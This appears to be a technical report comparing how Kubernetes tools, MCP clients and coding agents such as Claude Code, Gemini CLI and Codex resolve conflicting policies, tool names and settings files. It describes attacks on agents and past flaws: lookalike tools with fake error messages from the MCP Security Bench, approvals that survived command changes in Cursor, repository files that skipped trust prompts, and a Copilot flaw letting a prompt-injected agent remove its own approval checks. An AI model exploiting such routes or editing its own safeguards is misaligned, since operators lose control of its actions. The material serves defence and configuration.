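| Rules in force | Intended result for 1.1.1.2 | Result in affected versions |
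|---|---|---|
| The broad deny alone | Denied | Denied |
| The broad deny, plus a policy that allows 1.1.1.2 and "all" | Denied | Allowed |
| The broad deny, plus a policy that allows 1.1.1.2 and "world" | Denied | Denied |

Cilium uses "world" to mean everything outside the cluster. It looks almost the same as "all" in this setting, but it did not trigger the flaw.

For that one address, Cilium behaved as if the most specific rule took precedence, although it was supposed to use deny-overrides. An administrator who read both policies and expected deny-overrides would have predicted the wrong result. Because the narrower policy came from a single namespace, a team could have accidentally undone a cluster-wide restriction.

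GitLab classes the weakness as "Insecure Automated Optimizations", which suggests the fault lay in how Cilium condensed the rules. MITRE's *CVE-2024-47825* (2024) classes it as incorrect default permissions. Cilium translates policies into a table for each endpoint, such as a pod, and separate rules can produce competing entries for the same destination. *CFP-23380*, a proposal to add an explicit order to Cilium's policies, explains that the translation must therefore account for precedence.

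The flaw affected versions 1.14.0 to 1.14.15 and 1.15.0 to 1.15.9. Versions 1.14.16 and 1.15.10 fix it. Users who could not upgrade could replace "all" with "world", or remove the option that disabled default deny and write the allow rules they needed, according to cvedb.faster.cz's *CVE-2024-47825* (2024). The flaw scored 4.0 out of 10, a Medium rating.

A 2026 flaw in Cilium affected clusters with a custom name. When a standard NetworkPolicy allowed only a range of addresses, Cilium could misread it and also admit traffic from every pod in the policy's namespace (GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Cilium/Cilium package*). NetworkPolicies can only add permissions, so a team could not have blocked that traffic by writing another one.

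### When two attached policies disagree

The Gateway API cannot merge all policies by adding them together, because some settings, such as the time limit for a route, can have only one value. People often change these settings by attaching a separate policy object to a gateway or a route, so two teams can attach conflicting policies without knowing it.

Gateway API's *GEP-713* sets out how controllers should choose between policies. In the simplest case, where the policies attach to the same object and the controller does not merge them, it applies the oldest. If two have the same creation time, it picks the one that comes first alphabetically by namespace and name. It rejects the others and should mark them as not accepted.

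When policies attach at different levels, such as a gateway and one of its routes, precedence depends on level before age. The route's policy takes precedence over a *default* on the gateway, but an *override* on the gateway takes precedence over the route's policy. The route's policy normally replaces the gateway's default entirely. If the gateway's default required a login and limited the rate of requests, and the route's policy set only a new rate limit, the route would no longer require a login. Controllers can offer a merge that replaces only the conflicting settings, but that option is still experimental.

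When two defaults apply to the same route, the procedure treats the older policy as the established one. An established default gives way to a challenger, so the newer policy should win. Envoy Gateway's *Gateway API Extensions* says that the oldest takes precedence for its traffic policies. The Gateway API permits custom strategies, so administrators have to check what their own controller does.

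Preferring the older policy makes practical sense. Gateway API's *API Design Guide* tells controllers to avoid breaking things that already work, and a mistake in a new policy does less harm if it leaves existing traffic alone. But neither an object's creation time nor its name, which its author chose, shows who was entitled to set the rule. Suppose a developer attaches a lax test policy to a route in March, and the security team attaches a strict one in June. The developer's policy will predictably win, leaving the route with the wrong protection. Android's "first one in wins" rule was just as predictable. A policy's age can also change for reasons unrelated to authority. If a team deletes and recreates its policy while rebuilding a namespace, that policy becomes the newer one.

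The people affected by a policy may not know that it exists. GEP-713 illustrates this with a story about a developer, Ana, whose service receives far more requests than its clients seem to send. A policy that she lacks permission to see is retrying failed requests throughout her namespace. When a colleague deletes it, alarms go off for every service in the namespace, because they all depended on it. About 47 policies affect Ana's part of the system. GEP-713 recommends that controllers mark each affected object and name the responsible policy, but updating many objects after every change can overload the API server.

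Kubernetes checks authority before any tie-break. Roles determine who can create a policy, and a policy that targets another namespace needs the owner's consent, through a ReferenceGrant or something equivalent, unless the policy gives its author no extra access. Levels also help, since a central team often controls the gateway. When these checks leave only policies whose authors have equal authority, age is a reasonable way to choose between them. An agent's operator and its providers do not have equal authority, so software that merges their rules should compare each author's authority first and use age only between rules from the same author.

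## Tool and server names in the Model Context Protocol

Kubernetes namespaces let two teams each run a Service called `checkout`. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, has no shared system of namespaces. A tool's name is unique only within the server that offers it, and an agent often uses several servers, so two of its tools can have the same name. Agent software also records a person's approval of a server under the server's name, which has caused at least one serious flaw.

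### One list from several servers

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a company's documents or reading a code repository. It runs either on the user's machine or at a web address. The agent's software includes a *client* that connects to each server. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP programming libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

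The client asks each server for its tools and receives each tool's name, description and input format. It combines these into one list for the model to read. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to a server, which runs the tool and returns the result. A server's developers don't know what else is on the list, and developers of different servers may choose the same obvious name, such as `search`.

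Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (28 July 2026), the part of the specification that covers names, recommends that tool names be unique within a server and have 1 to 128 characters, made up of letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. A client that combines tools from several servers "SHOULD implement a disambiguation strategy", such as putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name, but it can ignore this recommendation and still follow the standard. The identifier should not be the name a server declares for itself, because two servers may declare the same one.

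The advice is recent. The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, published on 25 November 2025, recommended unique names within a server but did not mention collisions between servers.

Servers also supply *annotations* that describe how their tools behave, and they can change their tools at any time. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client that automatically approved any tool described as harmless would let each server set its own permissions.

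### How clients handle duplicate names

A client that finds two tools with the same name can add a prefix to each, reject one with an error, or keep only one, such as the last to load. If it keeps the last, a rule that allows `search` can start to cover a different tool when someone connects another server. Rejecting duplicates prevents this, but one server can then keep another's tool from loading, as one Android app could block another's installation. Prefixes let both tools load and let a rule refer to exactly one of them. Claude Code's permission rules use a prefix made of `mcp` and the server's label.

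*MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a name collision that occurred without prefixes. The report is undated but concerns version 0.48.2, which predates July 2025. A user had connected servers for GitHub and for Obsidian, a note-taking program, and both offered `get_file_contents`. When the user wanted a file from Obsidian, Cursor called GitHub's tool, which failed because the request didn't name a repository owner. The error revealed the mistake, but if both tools had saved files and accepted the same inputs, Cursor could have put a private note in a shared repository.

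Prefixing a tool's name with its server's label can also fail to prevent collisions. MCP's recommended characters for tool names include underscores, hyphens and dots, so if a client joins the label and the name with just one of these, two different pairs can produce the same combined name. Google's warning about underscores in Gemini CLI concerns a similar problem.

Server labels can also collide. According to Anthropic, if a server in an organisation's managed settings has the same label as one in a user's or project's settings, Claude Code uses the organisation's server. It saves the user's entry but does not use it. Precedence depends on the authority of whoever configured the server rather than load order. A user can still replace the organisation's server for one run with a command-line option, unless the organisation has taken exclusive control of MCP, but the allow list must permit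 the replacement. Anthropic also reserves the label `workspace` for internal use, so Claude Code skips any server configured with it and shows a warning.

Since July 2026, requests to remote servers have also included the tool's name in an HTTP header, so that a gateway can authorise a call without reading the rest of the message. The name therefore appears twice in each call, and Amazon's AppSync flaw showed the danger of checking one version of a value and acting on another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a "HeaderMismatch" error for requests whose headers and contents do not match.

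MCP's designers applied Hardy's distinction between names and capabilities to *handles*, the identifiers servers use to track work between calls. A server might return a handle for a shopping cart, which the model then includes when it adds an item. If the server authenticates its users, "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller may use that cart. MCP's security guidance suggests storing the cart under both the handle and a user ID from the caller's verified token. A server without authentication has to accept anyone who presents the handle, so its handles should be hard to guess and should expire.

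### How often models choose a lookalike

If two tool names are similar but not identical, the client's code finds no collision, and the model has to choose between them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models against this and other attacks in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They collected 304 working tools and altered copies of them to produce 405 hostile ones. They combined these with 65 ordinary tasks and six harmful goals to make 2,000 attack instances. The agents ran real tools, and an attack counted as successful if the agent's workspace showed the intended damage, such as a changed file. The average success rate was 40.35% across 12 attack types, made up of five single attacks and seven combinations.

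In the name-collision test, the hostile tool had a name similar to a genuine tool's. Calling the wrong tool does no damage by itself, so the researchers combined the similar name with a *false error*, a fake error message with instructions to do something harmful to get the tool to work. The attack succeeded only if the model both called the hostile tool and followed the instructions.

| Model | False error alone | Similar name and false error |
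|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.05% | 17.50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.21% | 16.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02% | 15.00% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.90% | 15.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 15.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 13.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 12.50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.86% | 6.25% |
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 0.00% |
| Average | 39.21% | 14.62% |

GPT-5's score of zero is little evidence of how well it chose between tools, because it hardly ever obeyed a false error. DeepSeek-V3.1's score is more informative because it usually obeyed false errors when it had no genuine tool to choose. The combined attack succeeded against it in only 13.75% of cases, which suggests that it usually called the genuine tool. Praising the hostile tool in its description attracted more calls than giving it a similar name. Combined with the same false error, praise had an average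 success rate of 30.38%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. The name-collision results don't follow that pattern, since the small Qwen3 8B did worst and GPT-5 did best. The percentages are consistent with about 80 trials per model, so differences of a few points mean little. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, so the figures are best treated as historical. The benchmark did not test identical names, which are mainly a problem for the client's code.

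The researchers also tried a separate model that looked for risky tool use. It reduced the average success rate across all attacks to 28.69%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 56.50% to 48.91%. Blocking an unapproved server from loading avoids having to judge each call, provided the software can identify the server reliably.

### An approval that survived a change of command

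A client starts a local server by running a command on the user's machine. The MCP security guidance requires any client that offers one-click setup to show the user the exact, full command first. The user's approval should apply only to that command.

A shared project can include a file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and a command. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and recorded the approval under the entry's name. Someone who could edit the shared file could later change the command, and Cursor would run the new one on a colleague's machine without asking again.

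The three researchers work for the security company Check Point, which reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. It affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025). Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning it in the release notes, and Check Point published its findings on 5 August. Tenable rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and reports that nobody exploited it before disclosure.

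Android had a similar flaw that let an app keep a permission after someone had changed what the permission meant. Cursor was also a confused deputy, because it used the user's authority to run programs on behalf of whoever had edited the file.

When Check Point tested the repaired version, any change to an entry, even an added space, brought up a new approval prompt. This is safe, but harmless edits can trigger many prompts, and people who see too many may stop reading them. The approval covers only the text of the entry, so Cursor has no change to detect if someone replaces the program that the command starts. A remote server's owner can likewise change what its tools do without changing its address.

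### Allow lists by name, address or command

Organisations can also decide centrally which servers their developers may use. The simplest allow list contains server names, but in many products the user chooses the name. A developer could then get an unapproved server past the list by giving it an approved name, such as `github`.

GitHub reduced its reliance on names over about a year. In September 2025, a test version of the VS Code editor checked local servers only by ID, which GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) called "a known limitation". Two months later, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) announced that the editor would check remote servers by both name and address. On 6 August 2026, GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) introduced lists that can identify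 a remote server by its address and a local one by its exact command and arguments. The lists can also use names, but only as a convenience, "not a security control". GitHub converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so respelling an address can't bypass the list.

GitHub still offers the older method, in which a company runs its own registry of approved servers, but recommends the new one. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, the older method checks only names or IDs, and users can bypass it by editing configuration files. That is weaker than what GitHub announced for remote servers in November 2025. If a user has Copilot licences from several organisations, GitHub applies an enterprise's policy over an organisation's, and then the stricter policy. If the policies are still tied, GitHub uses the most recently uploaded registry, whereas the Gateway API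 gives precedence to the oldest policy.

Claude Code has the same three ways to identify a server, and Anthropic gives the same warning about names. Once an allow list contains any address pattern, every remote server subject to the list must match one, so a name is no longer enough. For local servers, Claude Code compares the command and its arguments exactly but ignores the environment variables set for the server. Anthropic tells administrators who need to control those variables to define the server themselves. A deny rule that spells out a host but gives no port blocks only the standard port, so it misses servers on the host's other ports.

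According to OpenAI, Codex enables a server only if both its name and its identity match an approved entry. The developers' note on the change, *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml (#9101)*, gives the identity as a local path or a web address and explains that checking it stops users from getting around the list by renaming a server. Requiring the name as well keeps it fixed, which is useful if other rules refer to the server by name. The developers acknowledge that someone could still replace the program at an approved path. They considered recording a fingerprint of the program's contents, but every update would then break the match.

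| Product | Remote servers | Local servers | Name | When several layers apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Address, with wildcards | Exact command and arguments | Optional, for convenience | A server must pass every layer |
| Claude Code | Address, with wildcards | Exact command and arguments | Optional, for convenience | Allow lists add up unless an administrator locks them; any deny wins |
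| OpenAI Codex | Address and name | Path and name | Required | The earlier layer wins for each setting |

In GitHub's new system, adding a layer can only narrow the choice of servers, although an enterprise can let its teams override its lists. In Claude Code, a user's own allow list can broaden the organisation's unless an administrator turns on a setting that keeps only the organisation's list. A similarly named setting locks only permission rules, so an administrator who turned on that one alone would still let users broaden the list of allowed servers. If nobody has set an allow list, Claude Code loads every server that the deny list doesn't block.

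An update to Claude Code also changed the effect of existing allow lists. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked servers from an organisation's managed MCP file against the allow list, and some administrators may have relied on this to keep a few of those servers from loading. Later versions exempt most of these servers from the check, so they start without a prompt or notice the first time a user runs the new version. Anthropic advises administrators to add deny rules before upgrading.

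Some other products still identify local servers by name. Cline compares the name in the user's configuration with an approved ID. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* uses the name of the software package and the type of registry it comes from. This is better evidence of the server's identity than a label the user made up, but the approval covers every version of the package. If Amp can't reach the company's registry, it blocks every server it would have checked there.

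### Consent given to a proxy

An MCP server may need access to a user's account with another service, such as an online calendar. It usually gets this through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. The service asks the user for consent and then issues a *token*, which the program presents with each request.

The MCP security guidance describes a confused deputy that can arise when a server acts as a proxy between many clients and one such service. The proxy has a single client ID with the service, whichever client it is acting for. The flaw requires four conditions:

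1. The proxy uses the same ID with the service for all its clients.
2. New clients can register with the proxy automatically.
3. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that the user has consented to the proxy.
4. The proxy does not ask for separate consent for each client.

Suppose a user has connected a trusted client to a calendar through the proxy. An attacker registers another client and persuades the user to open a link that starts a new request. The service recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips its consent page. The proxy then sends an authorisation code to the attacker's client, which can exchange it for access to the user's calendar.

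The user consented to the proxy acting for one client, but the calendar service recorded only the proxy's ID. AWS's external ID addresses the same problem for vendors. In MCP, the proxy has to tell its clients apart, because the calendar service has no record of them.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a proxy with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each automatically registered client before it forwards a request. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved. Its consent page must show the client's name, the access requested and the address that will receive the result. The address matters because a hostile client could register under a familiar name. The proxy must also check that the address exactly matches the one the client registered. Any cookie that records consent must apply to one client only.

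The July 2026 specification discourages automatic registration in favour of *Client ID Metadata Documents*, in which a client's ID is a web address that holds information about the client. A stranger would need control of that address to change the information, so the ID is better evidence of ownership than a name typed into a form. This method does not protect clients that receive the result on the user's machine, because the `localhost` address they use does not belong to any one program. Existing systems can keep using automatic registration for now, and proxies that support it still need the separate consent.

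The specification also forbids a server from accepting a token issued for a different service or passing a client's token on to another service. To call another service, the server must get its own token for it. A server that passed tokens on could bypass limits that depend on who is calling, and the second service's logs might attribute the requests to the wrong program.

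## Settings files in coding agents

A coding agent usually reads its settings, such as its allow list of MCP servers, from several text files. The company writes some, the user writes others, and some come with a project that the user has downloaded from a stranger. The software infers who wrote each file mainly from its location, and several published flaws came from mistakes in this inference.

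### Five levels in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranks its settings in five levels.

| Level, highest first | Where the settings are | Usual author | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | A system folder, a device management profile or Anthropic's admin console | The company's administrators | Every project on the machines or accounts they manage |
| Command line | Options typed when starting Claude Code | Whoever starts the session | That session |
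| Local | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project | The user | That user's copy of the project |
| Project | `.claude/settings.json` in the project | The team, or whoever published the code | Everyone who downloads the project |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` | The user | All of that user's projects |

Some settings, such as the choice of model, can have only one value. If two levels set different values, Claude Code normally uses the one from the higher level. Anthropic gives the example of a team whose project file selects Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who prefers Opus 5.5 can select it in the local file without affecting the rest of the team.

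For most lists, including permission rules, Claude Code combines the entries from every file, so no file can remove another's entries. Allows, asks and denies are separate lists. If a higher-level list replaced a lower one of the same kind, a developer who approved a single test command in the local file would discard every allow in the team's project file, and one who added a single deny there would discard all the team's denies. A few lists don't merge. For example, the order of backup models matters, so Claude Code takes the whole list from the highest level that has one.

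When permission rules conflict in Claude Code, deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow, as described earlier, regardless of the author's level or how specific the rule is. A user's deny therefore blocks an action that the company allows, and a narrow allow cannot make an exception to a broad deny.

Anthropic describes one exception to deny-overrides, which involves *mods*, add-ons that can answer permission checks. On a personal machine without managed settings or a company login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. If the machine has either, the deny rule holds by default.

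### Trusting a folder

Anyone who publishes a project can include a settings file, and for many settings that take a single value, that file overrides the user's own. Claude Code can run commands called *hooks* automatically at certain points in its work. A user can turn hooks off in their own settings file, but a project's file can turn them back on. Anthropic therefore advises people who run Claude Code automatically on someone else's code to turn hooks off on the command line, which overrides the project's file.

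In an interactive session, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a new folder before it applies the project's allow rules. The prompt lists these rules for the user to review. The project's deny and ask rules take effect without waiting for an answer, because they can only restrict the agent. Automated runs never show the prompt. They skip the project's allow rules and print a warning, unless the user has already trusted that exact folder.

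The local file is harder to classify because it is in the project's folder but normally belongs to the user. Claude Code checks whether Git, the program that tracks a project's files, is tracking the local file. If so, the file may have come with the project, and its allow rules don't take effect until the user trusts the folder. But running Git in an unfamiliar folder can execute code from that folder. Claude Code therefore delays the check until the user has trusted the folder or one above it, and in most places it treats the local file as the project's until then.

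Cloud sessions work on a fresh copy of the project on another machine and don't read the user or local settings file, so deny rules in those files don't apply. They also don't read a managed settings file on the developer's computer, but they do apply settings from Anthropic's admin console.

### One rule from each of three files

Suppose a company, a team and a developer each write one rule about the commands that Claude Code may run.

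| File | Rule | Author's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | Allow `Bash(npm run *)` | The company lets the agent run a project's scripts |
| Project | Deny `Bash(npm run deploy *)` | The team wants a person to publish each release |
| Local | Allow `Bash(make test *)` | The developer is tired of approving the tests |

An administrator can also turn on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in every file except the managed ones. The table below assumes that the developer trusts the folder and works in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before running most commands that no rule allows.

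| Command | All three files | Managed rules only |
|---|---|---|
| `npm run build` | Runs | Runs |
| `npm run deploy` | Refused | Runs |
| `make test` | Runs | Asks first |

When all three files apply, the team's deny rule overrides the company's allow rule, even though the company's file ranks higher. If the team had written an ask rule instead, Claude Code would prompt the user before each release.

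The managed-only setting stops the developer from permanently approving commands such as `make test`, as an administrator would expect. But it also lets the agent publish a release without asking. The team's deny rule was in the project file, and Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists deny and ask rules among those the setting discards. An administrator should therefore copy any important deny rules into the managed file before turning the setting on. A developer can still add a deny rule for one session on the command line, but until version 2.1.257, Claude Code dropped those rules the first time it reloaded its settings.

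A setting that makes managed rules the only source of permissions must also cover every other place that can grant them. *Skills*, packaged instructions for particular tasks, can approve tools in advance. Claude Code began ignoring such approvals in a project's own skills under this setting only in version 2.1.282. The setting can also block legitimate work. Cowork, an Anthropic product that runs on Claude Code, uses allow rules to open the folders a person has connected, and the setting removes those rules. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* tells administrators to add the folders to the managed policy.

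### Rules that mean something else in another file

Moving a rule between settings files can cause a naming failure, because the same text can refer to different things in different files. In a path rule, the folder that a single leading slash refers to depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a project's file, the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` covers the `secrets` folder in that project. In the user file, it covers `~/.claude/secrets` instead, so a developer who moved the rule there to protect every project would leave all of the projects' `secrets` folders readable.

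Claude Code also merges some permission rules into the settings of its sandbox, which limits what shell commands can reach. If a rule allows Claude's page-fetching tool to visit one host, sandboxed shell commands can connect to that host too. A rule that names no host lets the tool fetch any page but opens no hosts to shell commands, so the rule that looks narrower gives shell commands more access.

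A command rule matches a command's text, so it can miss an equivalent command written differently. The team's deny rule in the example covers the usual way to run the deployment script, but Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program. It recommends the sandbox for firm limits on files and networks.

### When administrators have several files

Managed settings can come from several sources. Claude Code ranks the admin console first, then device management profiles, then managed files. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. If a security team puts a managed file of deny rules on every computer and a colleague later sets a default model in the console, the deny rules stop applying. Claude Code doesn't warn anyone about the sources it skips, although a status command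 lists them.

Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to merge these sources instead. Merging combines permission lists and applies the strictest value for any setting that locks something. An allow list of servers comes entirely from the highest-ranked source that has one, so lower-ranked sources cannot add to it. Anthropic advises merging only if administrators control every source, since a lower-ranked one could contribute allow rules.

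Errors in a managed settings file can loosen or tighten the policy. Claude Code skips an invalid permission rule with a warning and enforces the rest, so an invalid deny rule has no effect. But if the server allow list is invalid as a whole, Claude Code treats it as empty and blocks the servers that the list governs. XACML leaves a similar choice between allowing and blocking to the enforcement point when the software cannot evaluate a rule.

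### Settings credited to the wrong author

Each of these four flaws, all since repaired, gave one author's settings or code the authority of another.

| Flaw | Actual author | Author the software assumed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | Whoever wrote the project | A user who had accepted the project | Version 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-33068, Claude Code | Whoever wrote the project | The user, choosing a permission mode | Version 2.1.53 |
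| CVE-2026-35603, Claude Code on Windows | Another user of the computer | The administrator | Version 2.1.75 |
| CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot | The agent | The user | August 2025 |

In CVE-2025-59536, starting Claude Code in a project folder was enough for it to be able to run code from the project before the user had answered the folder trust prompt. Refusing trust afterwards could not undo what the code had done.

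CVE-2026-33068 let a project skip Claude Code's trust prompt. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33068*, which scores the vulnerability 8.8 out of 10, Claude Code chose its permission mode before deciding whether to ask about trust. It took the mode from all the settings files, including the project's. If the project selected a mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code also opened the folder without asking about trust. MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) classes this as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision.

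Anthropic later added a stronger protection in version 2.1.257, which stops project and local files from selecting that mode even after the user has trusted the folder. Users must select it in the user file or on the command line, unless an administrator sets or forbids it. A mistimed trust prompt can therefore no longer let a project turn off permission prompts this way.

CVE-2026-35603 involved the highest level of settings, the administrator's. On Windows, Claude Code looked for these settings in a subfolder of `C:\ProgramData`, where ordinary users can create folders by default. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35603 Detail*, nobody had created the subfolder in advance, and Claude Code did not check who owned it. Any user of a shared computer could therefore create it and supply settings for everyone else who ran Claude Code there. As with Android's permission names, whoever claimed the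 location first got the authority that went with it.

The flaw was a danger only on computers with several users, and the victim had to start Claude Code after the file was in place. OSV's *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx* (2026) lists its severity as 7.3 under version 3 of the standard scale and 5.4 under version 4. Claude Code no longer reads the old location and now uses `C:\Program Files`, where ordinary users normally cannot write. Users can edit a Windows registry entry for Claude Code's managed settings, but Claude Code gives it the lowest priority and never merges it with an administrator's settings.

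The Copilot flaw let the agent edit its own settings, including the rules about which actions needed a person's approval. Those changes took effect as if the user had made them, so a prompt-injected agent could have removed the check meant to stop it. Microsoft released the fix in August 2025.

Claude Code normally asks before the agent changes anything in the `.claude` folder. Version 2.1.314 introduced an optional setting that stops the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside the project. The setting also stops these tools from changing Claude Code's settings files inside the project, since an edit there could turn the restriction off. It doesn't cover shell commands, for which Anthropic again recommends the sandbox.

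### Tiers in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI's policy engine sorts rules into five tiers, from lowest to highest priority: built-in defaults, extensions, the workspace (the project's own folder), the user and the administrator. Any rule in a higher tier overrides every rule in a lower one, so the user's rules take priority over the project's, unlike in Claude Code. In the example above, the company's allow rule would therefore let the agent publish a release by default. Claude Code would allow this only if it were set to ignore all rules except managed ones.

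The team's deny would have no effect in any case, because Google has disabled the workspace tier. This prevents a downloaded project from granting itself access through a policy file, but it also prevents a team from sharing its denies through one. Google still describes "three tiers" above a table that lists five. Its worked examples also use outdated numbers, giving a workspace rule a priority of 2.010 where the table implies 3.010.

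Gemini CLI still keeps its administrator's policies under `C:\ProgramData`, but it checks that ordinary users cannot write to the folder. On Linux and macOS, root must own the folder. If a check fails, Gemini CLI ignores the policies inside. This prevents an ordinary user from posing as the administrator, but if the real administrator sets the folder's permissions incorrectly, Gemini CLI ignores every deny rule in it.

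Administrators can also name additional policy folders in a system settings file or on the command line. Gemini CLI gives policies in those folders the administrator's rank without checking who owns the folders, on the grounds that the user or administrator supplied them explicitly. It ignores the additional folders if the standard folder contains any policy files, so a single file there prevents a command-line option from adding policies at that rank.

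As of August 2026, Google still warned that underscores in MCP server names can make Gemini CLI's policy rules fail silently. Gemini CLI builds a tool's full name by joining `mcp`, the server's name and the tool's name with underscores. Its policy parser treats the first underscore after `mcp_` as the end of the server's name, so it reads `my_server` as `my`. Google recommends using hyphens in server names and putting the server's name in a separate field of the rule.

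Claude Code's rules have a similar ambiguity because double underscores separate the parts of a tool's name but can also appear in a server's name, as in Anthropic's example, `reports__v2`. An allow rule for `mcp__reports__v2` covers only a server called `reports`, but a deny rule with the same text also covers every tool on `reports__v2`. A misreading can therefore cause an unnecessary prompt or refusal, which the user will notice.

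Gemini CLI also trusted workspaces too readily, applying their settings in automated runs without asking anyone. Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* reports that version 0.39.1 fixed this by requiring workspaces to be explicitly trusted in automated runs. The advisory also covers a flaw in "yolo" mode, which approves every tool call. In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed limits in a user's allow list, so a rule that permitted one harmless shell command permitted any shell command.

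These details now matter mainly to organisations, because Google planned to end Gemini CLI for individual users on 18 June 2026, according to OSTechNix's *Google Is Replacing Gemini CLI with Google Antigravity*. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that the replacement, Antigravity CLI, keeps several features, including hooks and extensions.

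### Administrator requirements in Codex

OpenAI's Codex separates preferences from limits. Preferences go in `config.toml`, which can be in the project, the user's home folder or a system folder. An administrator can also set defaults, but users can override them. Limits go in `requirements.toml`, which lists the values users may choose for certain settings. According to OpenAI, requirements override defaults from any location, and the interface prevents users from selecting a conflicting value.

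The sample in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* permits two sandbox modes, one that lets the agent only read files and one that also lets it write in the workspace. A user or project can select either mode but cannot turn the sandbox off. The sample also requires the agent to prompt the user before opening a command shell. For the settings they cover, these requirements work like intersection, because a choice takes effect only if both the user and the administrator accept it.

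A requirement on one setting leaves other settings open to change. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own setup, where a requirement keeps Codex in the sandbox and an ordinary preference adds a development folder to those it can write to. OpenAI does this on purpose, but an administrator who restricts only the sandbox mode should not assume that this also determines which folders the agent can change.

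Requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, a device management profile or a system file. The order of precedence is the same as in Claude Code, but OpenAI applies it to each setting separately, so a cloud requirement about web searches would leave the system file's sandbox requirement in force. Under Claude Code's default, a single policy setting in the admin console can displace an entire managed file.

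### Rules kept outside the project

Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, stores each project's permission rules in the user's home folder. According to Kiro's documentation, this prevents a downloaded project from supplying its own rules. Teams lose the convenience of sharing rules with the code, but Kiro doesn't need a way to determine whether rules that came with a download are trustworthy.

In Kiro, administrators can deny an action or require a prompt for it, but they cannot allow it. The company in the earlier example could not have written its broad allow rule for project scripts. The developer would have had to grant that permission, and a deny from any other source would still have overridden it.

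## NVIDIA OpenShell: operator, provider and agent rules in one policy

NVIDIA's OpenShell accepts network rules from the operator, providers and the agent, whereas Kiro refuses rules from a project's author. In June 2026, OpenShell's developers found that it could save a provider's rule as if the operator had written it. An agent could then keep its access to a host after the provider had removed that host.

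OpenShell was in beta at the time. In November it became a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, according to the foundation's *OpenShell* (2026).

### The gateway, the sandbox and the supervisor

OpenShell's central program, the *gateway*, stores policies, provider records and settings, and checks who may change them. The agent runs in a sandbox under a program called the *supervisor*, which starts it with few privileges and sends its network traffic through a proxy. The proxy checks where each connection is going and which program opened it. For web traffic, it can also check each request.

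The operator sets limits on files and processes when creating a sandbox, and has to create a new sandbox to change them. Network rules can change while the agent is working. According to NVIDIA's developer guide from June 2026, the supervisor keeps the last rules that worked if it cannot get an update from the gateway. This lets the agent keep working through an outage, but a revoked permission also stays in effect until the next successful update. Some open connections, such as long-lived data streams, continue even after that update.

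In June the supervisor ran inside the sandbox, next to the agent. By October, NVIDIA (2026) described it as running "completely separate to the sandbox". Its location matters because the supervisor fetched policies from the gateway and also sent some back, and the gateway saved those as the operator's own.

### What a provider contributes

A provider *profile* covers a type of service, such as GitHub, while a provider *instance* holds a credential for it. The operator attaches instances to sandboxes. OpenShell merges the provider's network rules only if the operator turns merging on for the gateway. Otherwise, attaching a provider delivers only the credential, and the operator has to write the network rules separately.

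In NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, each network rule has a key, programs and *endpoints* (hosts and ports). The key identifies the rule, while an optional display name appears in logs. An endpoint can also have an access level. For ordinary web requests, "read-only" covers the methods that fetch information, "read-write" adds most of the methods that change it but not deletion, and "full" covers everything.

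In an example from NVIDIA's documentation of May 2026, the operator lets Python read from a public library of packages and attaches a GitHub provider called `work-github`. The effective policy then has two network rules:

| Key | Author | Programs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| `custom_pypi` | Operator | Python | `pypi.org`, read-only |
| `_provider_work_github` | GitHub profile | `git` and `gh` | `api.github.com`, read-write; `github.com`, read-only |

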